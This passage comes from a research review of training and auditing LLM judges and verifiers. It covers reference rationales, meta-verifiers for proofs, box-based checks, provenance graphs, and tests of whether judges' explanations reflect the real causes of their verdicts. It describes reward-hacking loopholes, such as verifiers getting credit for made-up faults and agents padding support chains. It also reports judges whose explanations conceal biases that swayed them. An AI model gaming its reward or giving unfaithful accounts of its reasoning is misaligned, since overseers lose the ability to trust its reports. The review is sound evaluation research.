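Policies trained with R-Align's judges scored an average of 2.1 and 2.3 points higher, at the two judge sizes, than policies trained with verdict-only judges. They gained on six of the eight benchmarks at each size. Some of the largest gains were on WildBench and Arena-Hard, which both use LLM judges. With the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge, the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, fell to 26.9 from 32.0 before any training.

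Lai and colleagues also report that a score requiring both a correct verdict and an accepted rationale predicts the quality of the resulting policy far better than accuracy alone. On HelpSteer3, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.37. But much of the difference comes from RRM-32B. Among the six judges in the table, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81. Checking the rationale clearly helped identify one very bad judge, but these results don't show that accuracy is generally a poor guide.

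The reference rationales are the weakest part of the method. Most of the training data contains only a preference, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a justification for the response already labelled as better. Its instructions were to support the label, using minor differences such as tone or formatting if there were no important ones. The reference for these preference-only pairs is therefore a possible reason for the preference rather than the annotator's own. The exception is HelpSteer3, for which Gemini combined comments that people had written.

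Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have several valid rationales, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail the check. That evidence isn't independent, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and decided whether other rationales matched them. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness, between 1.6% and 5.6%. Other strong models may do well partly because they explain preferences as Gemini does.

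### Checking the faults found in a proof

A meta-verifier has an easier job when a fault is a matter of fact. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and give it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The verifier's reward was at first

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

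This left a loophole. Suppose a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and an expert scores it 0.5. A verifier that also outputs 0.5 gets the full reward, even if it overlooks the division and wrongly flags a missing case.

To close the loophole, mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults they described were real and justified the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on these scores, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. In the example, the verifier would get a reward of 0 for its complaint about the missing case if the meta-verifier detected that the complaint was made up.

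The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier that gave these ratings also supplied the reward, so some of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The final system's results are better evidence that the approach works as a whole, though they don't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution. According to mathematicians who assessed its proofs, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

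Shao and colleagues also trained the proof writer to assess its own proofs. Without this training, it tended to rate them as correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. The proof determined 76% of the writer's reward, and the accuracy of its self-assessment determined the other 24%. A worthless proof can therefore still receive 0.24 if the writer rates it as worthless, but receives 0 if the writer rates it as perfect.

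A meta-verifier can reject invented faults more easily than it can notice missed ones, because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues therefore label new proofs by running the verifier many times. If enough analyses report faults that the meta-verifier confirms, the proof gets the lowest score those analyses gave. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a perfect score of 1, even if it has a fault that the verifier missed every time. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. They say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

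### Would this work for essays?

A meta-verifier can check some of a judge's criticisms against the text. Suppose a judge marks down a letter of condolence because it uses the word "loss" four times in one paragraph. The meta-verifier can count the uses and reject the criticism if it's false. It could also check a claim that an essay contradicts itself or that a medical explanation leaves out a side effect.

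Unlike an invalid step in a proof, though, the repeated word may not be a fault, because it may be deliberate and moving. A meta-verifier can confirm that the judge described the letter accurately, but it needs somebody's standard of good writing to decide whether the repetition is a fault.

Wang et al. and Lai et al. both get that standard from reference reasons. The meta-verifier therefore mainly checks whether the judge's reasons resemble an annotator's or Gemini's, whereas in mathematics it looks for the fault in the proof. A judge may get no credit for noticing something true and important that the reference leaves out.

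### Who checks the meta-verifier?

If a model checks the judge, another model could check that model, and so on. Adding another model is worthwhile only if each check is easier than the last, and the sequence has to end with a person or a rule.

In R-Align, the chain of checks ends with people, but they checked only a small sample. GPT-OSS-120B checked rationales during training because Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive. Its decisions agreed with Gemini's to an F1 score of between 0.84 and 0.91, depending on the dataset. People then checked Gemini's decisions on 53 rationales, and the F1 score was 0.90. If about 60% of those rationales deserved to pass, as Gemini's own results suggest, a meta-verifier that passed everything would score 0.75. Gemini evidently did better than that, but 53 cases from a single dataset are weak evidence that a training signal is reliable.

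Models can be very bad at checking rationales when the question is vague. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), models explained why someone's request had been denied, and an exact check determined whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request granted. Three LLM judges approved 84–89% of the explanations when asked whether the stated reasons were correct. Their ratings barely separated explanations that would help from those that wouldn't, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked directly whether changing those facts would work, one of the judges scored 0.96. A meta-verifier should therefore probably be asked for a specific prediction instead of a general opinion. But the researchers needed the exact check to learn which judge they could trust to make that prediction.

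Legal rationales seem no easier for models to assess. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLM judges reached only fair agreement with a legal expert about whether rationales for court outcomes were sufficient, and often disagreed with one another about the same document. The sample had only 30 documents, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

### Replacing the second judge with a rule

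For images, developers can sometimes avoid the problem by having the verifier point to the fault. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained verifiers to decide whether an image matches its description. If it doesn't, the verifier draws a box around the part that is wrong, and a program compares the box with one in the training data:

overlap score = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

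Suppose both boxes are 10 units wide and 10 high, but the verifier's is 5 units too far to the right. They share an area of 50 and together cover 150, so the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Drawing a box around the whole image doesn't help, because it increases the total area the boxes cover.

The boxes worked about as well as written explanations. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, scored 65.4% on a test of image verification before training, 67.1% after training with boxes and 67.0% after training with explanations that another model checked. The main advantage of boxes was speed rather than accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues say that boxes "beat" text. The program took 0.02 milliseconds to score each sample, compared with 20 milliseconds for the checking model, and each training step took about 20% less time with boxes.

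Zhang and colleagues also claim that using a rule inherently prevents reward hacking. The rule does remove the risk of persuasive but false explanations, but a box shows only where a fault is. If the description asks for a red cup and the image shows a blue one, a verifier that wrongly objects to the cup's handle could draw nearly the same box as one that detects the wrong colour. Someone also has to supply the correct boxes.

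Zhang and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about how to combine the rewards for reaching a correct verdict and for locating the fault. If the location reward depends on a correct verdict, a weak verifier seldom gets any feedback about location. Zhang and colleagues found that training the two skills as separate tasks improved the verifier's verdicts more than linking the rewards in this way. This may not apply to written rationales, because the location task has its own exact score.

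For text, the closest equivalent is to tie each claim to recorded evidence. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that analyse data. Suppose an agent reports that sales rose 12% and therefore recommends that the company order more stock. VeriGraph automatically records which data and calculations produced each number, and the agent can attach the sales claim only to a value in those records. The agent must also state which earlier claims support the recommendation. A reader can then trace the recommendation back to the original sales table and find any step that fails.

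On average, the records supported 87.6% of the claims in the agent's answers, compared with 78.5% for the best conventional agent. Training that rewarded only the final answer lowered the share of supported claims from 85.3% to 76.5%. Similarly, rewarding judges only for their verdicts made their reasons worse.

But the rule checks only part of the chain. Jin and colleagues note that it enforces "provenance, not semantic truth", so an agent could attach the sentence "sales rose 12%" to a value that measures costs. A model rather than the rule judges whether each conclusion follows from the earlier claims. The training reward averages these judgements, so an agent could make up for one unsupported conclusion by adding several trivial steps.

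Well-supported claims don't necessarily make a good answer either. One partly trained version of the agent had evidence for 95.0% of its claims but scored only 37.8 overall, compared with 73.7 for the full version. For an essay, such records could show where the statistics came from, but they would be little help in judging whether the argument is worth reading.

### Did the stated reasons produce the verdict?

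A rationale can pass every check described so far and still not be the real cause of the verdict. Suppose the judge of the condolence letters gives a shared memory as its reason for choosing one letter. The memory is in the letter, and an expert praises it too. If the judge would have chosen that letter without the memory, because the letter was longer, the memory is a real strength but did not affect the verdict. A person can test this by changing one thing and seeing whether the verdict changes.

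In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of responses, then swapped the labels. For example, they dated one response 1950 and the other 2025. The text stayed the same, so any systematic change in the verdicts came from the labels. The table shows how much the date labels changed the rate at which judges chose the first of two stories, and how often the judges' explanations mentioned the dates.

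| Judge | Change in choice, percentage points | Explanations that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

An auditor who read only the explanations would almost never learn that the date mattered. On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but it still affected their verdicts. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no explanation that gave the label as a reason.

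Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that creative writing makes judges both more biased and less open about their bias. The date-label results support only the claim about openness, because the labels affected at least four of the six judges less on stories than on factual questions.

These results may not apply fully to judges trained by reinforcement learning. The six models are older, and none was trained specifically as a judge. The output format also put the verdict before the reason, so the written explanation probably came too late to influence the choice. Judges such as J1 write their reasoning first, so it can affect the verdict, though it doesn't always have to.

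*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that affected it. For example, the label "1950" might lead a judge to look for dated language, find some, and mark the story down for it. The dated language would then be a real cause of the verdict, although the judge wouldn't have looked for it without the label. Testing for this again raises the problem of checking the checker, because the study used a model to detect whether reasoning acknowledged a hint. That model agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4o.

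### Writing down the evidence first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether judges are harder to mislead if they must collect evidence before choosing. In most of the experiments, five small open models compared two summaries that said the same thing in different words, each labelled with a supposed source. In the version with locked evidence, the judge first wrote notes, supported by quotations, on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It then scored the summaries from those notes, which it couldn't change.

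Tapwal and colleagues showed the judges false labels, then revealed the true ones. Ordinary judges changed their verdict in 76–85% of cases, compared with 5–22% for judges with locked evidence.

Naming the criteria without locking the evidence didn't stop judges from favouring padded text, and sometimes made them favour it more. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary, verdicts shifted towards that summary by 4–11 percentage points for ordinary judges and by 9–14 points for judges told to consider the four criteria. With locked evidence, the shift was at most 2 points. One possible explanation is that judges can use criteria such as completeness to justify preferring the longer text.

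Locked evidence also made judges call 82–94% of the equivalent pairs a tie. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a policy can learn little from a judge that often declares ties. Locking the evidence also doesn't prove that the notes caused the scores, since the published prompt still shows the judge both summaries during scoring. Giving the notes alone to a fresh judge would be a stricter test. Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries, reported no confidence intervals, and left human checks of the explanations to future work.

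### Do rationales help human auditors?

An unfaithful rationale can still help an auditor catch a mistake. If a judge claims that an ad is under 100 characters, anyone can count them, whatever led to the verdict. Before automating the labelling, Shao and colleagues had their verifier analyse each proof several times to point out possible faults, which experts then reviewed. They say this makes annotation more efficient, which is plausible because a mathematician can confirm a specific fault faster than find it.

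A rationale doesn't help the auditor in this way if it says only that one letter is "warmer" or "more engaging". The auditor still has to read both letters to decide whether to agree, and a confident explanation may make a poor verdict harder to question. Judges rewarded only for their verdicts come to rely on this kind of praise, so their rationales may be least useful on tasks where the auditor has no other check.
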